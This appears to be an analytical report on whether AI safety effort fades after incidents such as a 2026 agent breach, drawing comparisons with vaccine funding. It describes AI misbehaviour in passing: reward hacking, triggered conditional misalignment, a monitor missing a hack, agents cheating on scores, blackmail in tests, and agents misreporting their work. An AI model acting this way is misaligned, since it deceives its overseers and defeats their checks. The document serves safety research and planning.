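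The acceleration raises the amount of safety work needed. If a company does the same amount of safety work each month while its models improve twice as fast, it does half as much work for each step in capability. Safety spending could therefore stay level, or even rise, while preparation got worse. The acceleration does not prove that Amodei's call to slow down was insincere, because he wanted companies to slow down together, and a company that slowed alone might fall behind.

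### How do the promises compare with the law?

The one-page White House accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow development. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check those controls, and hire independent external auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). President Trump described the accord as self-policing.

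The companies' commitments became more specific over the next two months. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and said they would aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. These are the first dates on which someone can check whether the companies kept their promises, though there is no penalty for missing them.

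| Measure | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | First target date is December 31 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois audit requirement | State law | Due to begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Sponsor rewriting it |
| Utah safety bill | State bill | Withdrawn; sponsor plans to reintroduce it |
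| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | State law | Replaced with a weaker version in May 2026 |

State laws are harder to drop than promises, and they can take effect long after public interest has passed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so it is not a response to the breach. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, when many people may have forgotten the events of July 2026. The purchase agreement that kept Ebola vaccine doses available after the West African epidemic also preserved a decision after public interest had faded.

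Laws can still weaken before anyone uses them. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The original act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so its replacement is only indirect evidence about rules for advanced models.

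Congress could also override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are central to the New York and Illinois laws. On November 19 one of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws remain in effect, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her office has not released the full text.

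Governors of both parties asked Congress on November 22 to preserve state authority over consumers, workers and children, but they wanted Washington to oversee national and international risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Those risks probably include many of the risks from advanced models. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, also wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks, but he still planned to reintroduce a state bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

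Political attention remained high after the summer. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The poll grouped AI with data centers, so some of those voters may have cared more about a data center near their home than about AI safety. More than two dozen House members also joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to respond when AI systems fail.

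That attention may not produce a law. Some incoming committee leaders opposed a special panel on AI to protect their own authority. Democrats planned to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but also to investigate a chip export scandal and the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. New political controversies could draw time and attention away from AI safety, much as new outbreaks drew money away from SARS and Zika.

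### Would the law notice a contained incident?

The European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, usually require confirmed harm before a company has to report an incident, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, has to be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The main exception is when a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls.

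International health rules require a country to report even a single case of SARS to WHO, because waiting for many people to fall ill could make the outbreak impossible to stop. By contrast, under most current AI rules, a company that contains an incident before anyone is hurt may have no duty to tell the authorities. Public attention then depends on whether the company or its victim chooses to disclose the incident, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did.

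The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31. It found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. Some governments may have private arrangements that the review could not count.

### What happened to earlier promises?

In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Others familiar with its work told reporters that it never received anything close to the promised share.

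OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to its alignment team but gave outsiders no way to check whether the team received it. The pledge did not follow an incident, so it shows whether a promise lasted rather than whether alarm faded. It still resembles some vaccine programs, because the team needed a resource that the company's other projects also needed. Some of the alignment research continued because some members moved to other groups, but the team that had been promised the computing power no longer existed.

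In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a different promise, which was to halt development if its models got ahead of its safety procedures. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, reported that it did so partly because rivals with weaker protections might set the pace if it stopped alone. That summer, Anthropic paused some of its training and testing anyway. Changes in written policy are an unreliable measure of demand for safety measures, because a company may break its promises or take precautions it no longer promises.

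OpenAI's response to an incident in April 2025 lasted longer. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It promised to treat such behavior problems as a reason to block a release, and to collect more user feedback before release. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that the new model gave far fewer sycophantic answers in the company's own tests.

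Measuring sycophancy again took few resources compared with giving a research team a large share of the company's computing power, which may help explain why the response lasted. The same release also showed that users do not always want the safer product. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users complained about losing the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. These users had various reasons for preferring GPT-4o, including its warmer style, but some of the commercial pressure on the company clearly did not favor caution.

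### Why demand might persist

The best reason to expect demand to last is that the threat is growing. SARS disappeared and Zika became rare, while AI models are becoming more capable and more companies are building them. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon reach abilities similar to those behind the breach. Its review since July has led it to notify more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents.

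If incidents recur often enough, attention may not have time to fade. As an illustration, suppose each incident adds 100 units of demand and half of all demand disappears every six months. With an incident every six months, demand eventually moves between 100 and 200 units. With one every two years, it peaks at about 107 and falls to about 7 before the next. Frequent AI incidents could similarly support steady safety work, even though SARS and Zika outbreaks were too rare to do the same for vaccine work.

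AI developers also suffer more of the harm from their failures than vaccine companies do. A drug company that drops a Zika vaccine does not suffer the next Zika outbreak. OpenAI's models compromised the company's own research systems, and the response delayed its most important projects. Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, also has investors to reassure. Both companies therefore have a selfish reason to prevent similar failures, but less reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

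Customers also create demand for safety measures. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files wants the agent to follow instructions and stay within its permissions, so better alignment can make a product easier to sell. But customers mainly pay for safety in the products they use. Before July, OpenAI had stronger protections on its public products than on some internal tests, and Anthropic's security drive that spring had largely missed evaluations. Valneva's sales of IXIARO kept its factory running but did not pay for the next Zika trial, and sales of reliable AI agents may similarly leave parts of internal research unprotected.

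### When incidents become routine

Frequent incidents could also make people less alarmed by each new one. In the example above, suppose incidents occur every six months but each adds only half as much demand as the one before. Demand would still reach 100 units after the second incident, then fall to 75 after the third, 50 after the fourth and about 31 after the fifth. It would keep falling even though the incidents continued. Lasting demand therefore depends on companies and governments continuing to react strongly.

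Two AI companies have already shown small signs of how this could happen. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. At OpenAI, one team noticed early signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled an initial security incident on July 5 did not understand how serious the problem was. Neither example shows that staff had become used to failures, and both companies have since tightened their procedures. But people who receive many warnings have to decide which ones matter and may start to ignore a kind of warning that has rarely led to harm.

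Some problems may never produce a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing harms that affect many people a little at a time. They cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems. But if ChatGPT contributed to some of them, public alarm would have no single starting date, and no new event would restore interest later.

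The public might reasonably react less to later incidents if companies were getting better at containing them. Attention would then fall partly because the risk had fallen, as it did after the Zika epidemic left many people immune. Telling this apart from complacency requires knowing how often serious failures happen and how close they come to causing major damage. Companies hold most of that information, and many reporting rules do not require them to share it when they prevent the harm.

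### Is it too early to see a decline?

Zika vaccine funding halved about every 12 and a half months after its peak. If demand for AI safety measures had fallen at that rate during the roughly four and a half months between OpenAI's disclosure in July and the White House meeting in December, it would have dropped by about 22 percent. A change of that size would be easy to miss without consistent figures, which nobody outside the companies has.

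Demand may also still be rising, even if it later fades. The US Congress approved emergency Zika money seven months after WHO declared the emergency, and worldwide funding for Zika vaccines peaked the following year. Seven months after OpenAI's disclosure will be February 2027, soon after the new Congress meets. The federal task force that Trump announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around then. The growth so far could therefore reflect either lasting demand or an ordinary surge that has yet to end.

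More incidents in August and September make it harder to tell whether demand fades, because each may have renewed attention before the effect of the last one wore off. A few months of evidence cannot show how fast demand falls. That would require tracking the same measures for several years, preferably including a long period without a major incident. These could include how many staff work on alignment, how much computing power goes to monitoring, and which tests companies still run.

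## How could alignment techniques reach readiness after attention falls?

A vaccine that has finished phase 2a can enter an efficacy trial soon after an outbreak starts, while one with only animal data may need years. Alignment techniques have no agreed equivalent of these phases, so "ready" can describe anything from a technique that worked in one experiment to one that a company uses every day. Defining five stages of readiness would distinguish these cases.

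| Stage | What the team has done | Rough vaccine equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small model | Shown that the technique reduces a failure in a small model | Protection in animals |
| 2. Frontier model | Repeated the result on a current frontier model | First human trials |
| 3. Side effects and cost | Measured what else the technique changes, and the computing power and staff time it takes | Larger safety and dose trials |
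| 4. Training pipeline | Built the technique into the process that produces released models | Factory production |
| 5. Assigned | Named a team to run it and written down the condition for using it | Stored doses with an approved trial protocol |

NASA similarly rates its technology on nine levels, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on rating AI systems, describes a machine-learning version in which a project can move back to an earlier level. Alignment techniques need the same rule, because a result from last year's model may not hold for this year's.

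### Where do current techniques stand?

Inoculation prompting has moved through these stages unusually quickly. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. The model learns to connect the behavior with the instruction, and behaves badly much less once developers remove the instruction.

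*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) credits two research teams with introducing inoculation prompting in 2025. Anthropic researchers applied it the same year to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Anthropic then used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training. The company's April 2026 risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists it as a backup measure.

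The technique therefore reached the training pipeline within about a year, while researchers were still studying its side effects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that models trained with it can still misbehave when a trigger is present. Their models behaved well on standard tests but became misaligned when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. Those conditions are closer to Anthropic's training, so the risk there may be lower than in most of the experiments.

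Anthropic found another side effect when it tested the system that monitors its training. The monitor missed one reward hack because an inoculation prompt had described the behavior as permissible. Safety measures can evidently interfere with each other, and a team may not discover this until it runs them together.

Inoculation prompting has therefore reached the fourth stage without completing the third. That order is defensible for a backup measure, since Anthropic also checks its training tasks and monitors the results. For the fifth stage, Anthropic would need to specify who decides when to expand or withdraw the technique and what evidence they would use. Its account of Mythos Preview's training includes neither.

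Africa and Holmes proposed a variant that is still at the first stage. They replaced the English instruction with a new token (a unit of text) that they added to the model's vocabulary and removed before use, so that users could not type it. They tested the variant on three open models of 27 billion to 32 billion parameters, with 5,000 training examples each. When a user typed the original English instruction, 12 to 32 percent of answers were misaligned under an earlier version of the method, compared with at most 8 percent under the variant.

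The variant did not work against sycophancy or harassment, and on one of the three models it weakened a trait the researchers wanted to keep. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method and found that every prompt cue it tried raised misalignment. Publishing these results early is useful because a company choosing a technique after an incident would otherwise have to discover them itself.

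### Money that outlasts the incident

Universities and nonprofits can often reach the first stage on a modest grant. The Alignment Project, a UK AI Security Institute fund, pays for this kind of work. It launched with over £15 million on July 30, 2025, according to the institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported in February that new pledges, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI, had raised the total to over £27 million.

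The first funding round supported more than 60 projects with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant was no more than about £450,000. Researchers can also receive computing power, advice from the institute's staff and investment from private funders. Other backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and government bodies in Canada and Australia.

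In March 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect a second round that summer. By August the institute thought a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though it still planned other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change. Interest in AI safety was high that summer because of the Hugging Face breach, so fading attention probably doesn't explain it. A research group that had planned around the second round would have faced the same funding gap whatever the cause.

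Multi-year grants would help groups survive such gaps. A funder could also set aside the full cost of taking a technique to the fifth stage and pay it out as the team passes each stage. The best time to commit the money is before an incident or in the first weeks after one, when executives and legislators are most willing to spend. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team shows why an outsider should hold the money or be able to check that it arrives.

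An independent body should also decide when the commitment ends, because a developer could end the work once the incident is out of the news. The body could stop the work only if the technique has reached the fifth stage or tests show that it does not work. The second condition matters because a protected budget can otherwise keep a bad project going. CEPI dropped weak vaccine candidates for the same reason.

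*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry that could hold such commitments. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had reserved. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and the rules for auditing the plans. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. Mengesha designed the registry for crisis response, but the same panel could judge whether a company had finished a safety project it promised after an incident.

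### Keeping a supply of test cases

The second cause of the vaccine failures, a shortage of cases to test on, is much easier to remedy in AI. Vaccine researchers could not create Zika cases without infecting volunteers, but AI researchers can copy a model, run it thousands of times and deliberately train it to fail.

A company can preserve a model that failed as a source of test cases, along with a record of its instructions, the tools it used and what it did. Without the record, researchers may be unable to recreate the circumstances of the failure. They also need the old model to test a fix, because a newer one may no longer have the problem.

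Another source is a model deliberately trained to show a known failure, called a model organism. Dubiński and colleagues trained one on 6,000 recipes, in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were safe. A version trained with 20 percent harmful recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but it gave them in up to 8.7 percent of cases when the question mentioned the sea or fishing. Other teams can use a model like this to check whether their tests would detect a hidden failure.

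Testing a technique is much cheaper on a model that fails more often. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a technique that halves the failure rate, with the usual 5 percent false-positive rate. If the original model fails in one run out of 10,000, they need about 470,000 runs with the technique and the same number without it. If they train a model to fail in one run out of 10, they need about 430 of each. If each run takes two days and costs $4 an hour, the total cost falls from about $180 million to about $165,000.

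A model organism has to fail for reasons similar to the real model's, or tests on it will measure the wrong thing. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents meant to teach it that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model expressed that belief under direct questioning and even in debate, but the stated belief was in effect a poor surrogate endpoint, because misalignment still spread after the model learned to reward hack. Inoculation prompts worked much better in the same study.

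Anthropic has a procedure for turning observed failures into lasting tests. When an audit or a user's experience reveals a problem, the company builds a fixed test that recreates it and uses the test to compare possible fixes. It takes the training data for the fix from sources other than the test. It also keeps its audits and monitoring separate from this process, so that it can later use them to check whether the fix works more generally. The procedure works only for problems someone has noticed. With Mythos Preview, the most concerning early behavior appeared during internal use, not in the company's evaluations.

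### Everyday uses and orderly pauses

Companies fund techniques that improve ordinary products even when nobody is worried about a disaster. Inoculation prompting is one example, because it targets reward hacking. Customers notice when a model writes code that passes tests but doesn't work. Reducing sycophancy or invented facts also improves products.

Commercial demand does less to support work on failures that customers rarely see, such as a model behaving differently when it detects signs of a test. A company could still assign that work to a product team. For example, the team that maintains the training tools for reducing sycophancy could rerun an experiment on hidden goals whenever a new model is ready.

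If a technique has no such use, the team should pause work on it in an orderly way, leaving code that still runs, the training data, the test results including failures, and a list of the models on which it worked. One person should remain responsible for the technique and have time scheduled to rerun the main experiment. Dubiński and colleagues published their code, which helps, but a new team cannot learn from code alone which results were fragile or why the old team rejected an alternative.

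Research groups already have a low-effort way to record much of this. In the study of automated researchers described next, every AI agent had to write a short paper before training a model. The paper gave the reason for the method, its data and its settings, and a monitor checked the text against the code. Nobody could change the paper after seeing the result. A team pausing a project could leave the same kind of record.

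### Can automated researchers shorten the work?

A technique that took weeks to develop instead of years would need much less protection from fading interest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of this work, using ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

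For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then shared the score with the other agents and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

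The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share achieved = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 40 to 70 percent on a test has made half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one test shows no improvement. An agent therefore could not score well by excelling at one test and ignoring the rest.

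The leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures, including on a test the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing also helped models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, they reduced the target behavior in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea as a starting point made no difference.

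This comparison favored the agents. They could see their scores and revise, while the people submitted an idea once and never learned its score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The study supports the narrower claim that agents can try many plausible methods cheaply. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

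Another experiment came closer to the second stage of readiness. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

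The agents could improve only what the researchers could already measure. A new kind of incident may have no test at first, and some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make each attempt far slower. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Cheating is another concern. The researchers found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating, but these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and later ones might.

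Even honest agents could mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research depends on judgments that are hard to check. Automated research could then contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving a company confident in a model that is not aligned. Chen and colleagues accept this limit, which is partly why they chose failures with clear tests. For now, automated researchers are most useful for finding candidates and repeating tests, and people still have to decide whether the tests measure the right thing.

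### One incident over 12 months

A hypothetical incident shows how much the starting stage matters. Suppose a company discovers that its AI agents have been misreporting their work, and stops them before anyone is harmed. It has two possible techniques. Researchers have shown one on a small model, while the other is already in the training pipeline but has no assigned team. These are the assumptions:

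- The company moves 12 people onto the problem at once, and their number halves every four months as they return to other work.
- Replicating the small-model technique on a frontier model takes 12 person-months, measuring its side effects and cost takes 20, and building it into the pipeline takes 30.
- The pipeline technique needs 6 person-months of checks on the newest model.
- Either technique then needs 2 person-months to assign a team and write the condition for using it.
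- Both techniques work, computing power is available, and extra people always speed up the work.

The small-model technique needs 64 person-months in total and the pipeline technique needs 8. If h is the number of months in which the staff halves, the work done by month t is:

person-months = 12 × (h ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

The team replicates the small-model technique after about five weeks and finishes measuring its side effects in the fourth month. By then almost half of the extra staff have left. After 12 months the team has done 61 person-months of work, only one or two people remain, and the technique is still not in the pipeline. The small-model technique reaches the fifth stage after 15 months, while the pipeline technique reaches that stage in about three weeks.

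The next table shows the effects of staff leaving faster or slower, and of two remedies for the small-model technique. The first remedy adds two permanent staff. The second assumes that automated researchers halve the work of replicating the technique and measuring its side effects, but do not help with the pipeline.

| Extra staff halve every | Small-model technique | With two permanent staff | With research work halved | Pipeline technique |
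|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Never finished | 15 months | Never finished | 3 weeks |
| 4 months | 15 months | 7 months | 7 months | 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3 weeks |

Two permanent staff help most when attention fades quickly. They contribute only 24 person-months a year, but they stay after everyone else leaves. Faster research saves as much time as the permanent staff do in the middle case, but it cannot rescue the project in the worst case, because building the technique into the pipeline becomes the bottleneck.

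A second incident would also help. If it came in month six and brought the team back to 12 people, the company would finish the small-model technique in month eight. Waiting for another failure is a bad plan, though the incidents of 2026 came close enough together for something like this to happen.

The example understates how long both techniques would take, because real teams need time to learn a project and adding people cannot speed up some training runs. The three-week figure covers checks and decisions, but not the 62 person-months already spent getting the technique into the pipeline. Training a new model with the technique could also add months. If only one prepared technique in five suited the eventual incident, the company would have spent 310 person-months to have the right one ready. That could still be a small effort for a large developer, but it explains why a company would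 rather wait.

### Planning for a warning shot

People who write about AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an alarming event that stops short of catastrophe and could prompt action. They disagree about how much action to expect from one.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, argues that a shock will help only people who were already preparing. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to produce effective action. For example, people must see the event as sudden and blame it on AI, and a suitable policy must already be available. The post examines cases including pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and concludes that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response, so it urges governments to act now.

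*Preparing for a warning shot*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more hopeful about what preparation could achieve. It argues that modern AI systems are uneven enough to fail visibly before they become uncontrollable, that the response could be good or bad, and that deciding on one in advance would reduce the influence of panic and self-interest. It also warns that such planning has its own dangers.

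The most practical advice comes from *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy*, another LessWrong post. It recommends that every organization working on AI write a detailed plan, with specific tasks, for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and update the plan twice a year. Its author had heard from people who found plans inspired by the memo very helpful after the Hugging Face breach. This evidence is secondhand and comes from people who already liked the idea, but it is one of the few reports of such a plan in use.

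These writers mostly want laws and policies to be ready. A plan for an alignment technique would need other details, which make up the fifth stage: which model to test first, who can reserve the computing power, which results would justify using the technique, and who can approve a delay to a release. The two kinds of plan also depend on each other, since a law requiring a safeguard achieves little if nobody has one that works.

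Preparation can also be a reason to continue AI development. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a hypothetical developer to spend most of its safety resources on preparation until AI speeds up research more than threefold, and to keep aggressively increasing its models' abilities during that period. The developer would have better AI systems for safety research but less time to prepare each technique. The writers who want development halted would reject that tradeoff.

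### Will a stored technique still work?

A vaccine taken out of storage is used against the same virus or a related one, but a stored alignment technique may have to work on a model with a different design, different training and new abilities. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that storing techniques is worthwhile.

The evidence on whether techniques carry over to new models is mixed. The methods discovered by Chen and colleagues still worked on larger models, but those models were far smaller than frontier ones. Africa and Holmes applied a single procedure to three models of similar size and got different side effects. A technique should therefore lose its second-stage status when a new generation of models arrives, and regain it only after another test.

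If a company releases a new model generation every four months and each retest takes the 6 person-months assumed in the example, retesting one technique would occupy one and a half people full time, and retesting ten would occupy 15. As with SARS vaccines, it makes sense to keep a few good candidates and drop the others. Automated researchers could considerably reduce the staff time needed, since they are good at tasks like rerunning a known test.

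Some of the work on an alignment technique will remain useful even if the technique fails. A record of the incident, a model organism and a good test would all help researchers develop a replacement, just as Baylor's experience with its SARS vaccine helped it make Corbevax.

### A quick patch or a sound fix

After an incident, executives want to show they have solved the problem. The quickest way to show this is to train the model on examples of good behavior until it passes the test it failed.

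Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can appear aligned on standard questions and still be misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, 22.3 percent were. Similarly, a misaligned model that was later trained on 10,000 examples of good behavior showed no misalignment on the standard test but was still misaligned in the coding format.

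Developing a sound fix takes longer. Anthropic spent several months on one for models that resorted to blackmail in tests, using training data very different from the tests. It has deliberately not tried to fix some other problems, including unwanted whistleblowing, because it has not yet studied their causes well enough. In the 12-month example, nearly half of the extra staff would have left before a four-month investigation ended.

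Companies can withdraw a model or limit its access within days while a smaller team looks for the cause. But the temporary measure could end the pressure to keep looking. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* raises a similar concern about policy, that governments might restrict the release of models while letting training continue at full speed. One reader replied that such limits would still slow AI development by making it less profitable.

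A company could protect the slower work by deciding before an incident what would count as a fix. The standard should include tests that the fix's developers have not seen, and prompts that resemble the original failure as well as ordinary ones. An outside evaluator could keep those tests.

### The developer as maker and buyer

Unlike a company making a Zika vaccine, an AI developer is the main user of the alignment techniques it creates. It can adopt a technique without negotiating a price or waiting for regulatory approval. This probably explains why inoculation prompting reached released models so quickly.

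When AI developers set the standard for their own alignment techniques, no outside buyer can insist on quality. A government can refuse to buy a weak vaccine, but a developer can lower its own standard when a deadline is close. Mengesha argues that companies will underinvest in preparing for failures because they pay the full cost while the benefits go to everyone. A developer might reject a technique that slows training by 10 percent even if using it would be worthwhile for society.

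Outside funders can take alignment techniques only part of the way to readiness. The Alignment Project can pay a university to develop a technique and demonstrate it on a small model, but only a developer can put it into a frontier training pipeline. A grant may therefore produce a technique with good early results that nobody takes further, as happened with the Geisbert vaccine.

A developer could offer something like a purchase commitment by promising that, if an outside technique meets a published standard, it will test the technique on its current model and publish the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft already help fund the Alignment Project, so they could start with the techniques it produces. Testing would take computing power and staff time. The companies could still reject a technique that failed, but they would find it harder to turn down a successful one without giving a reason.
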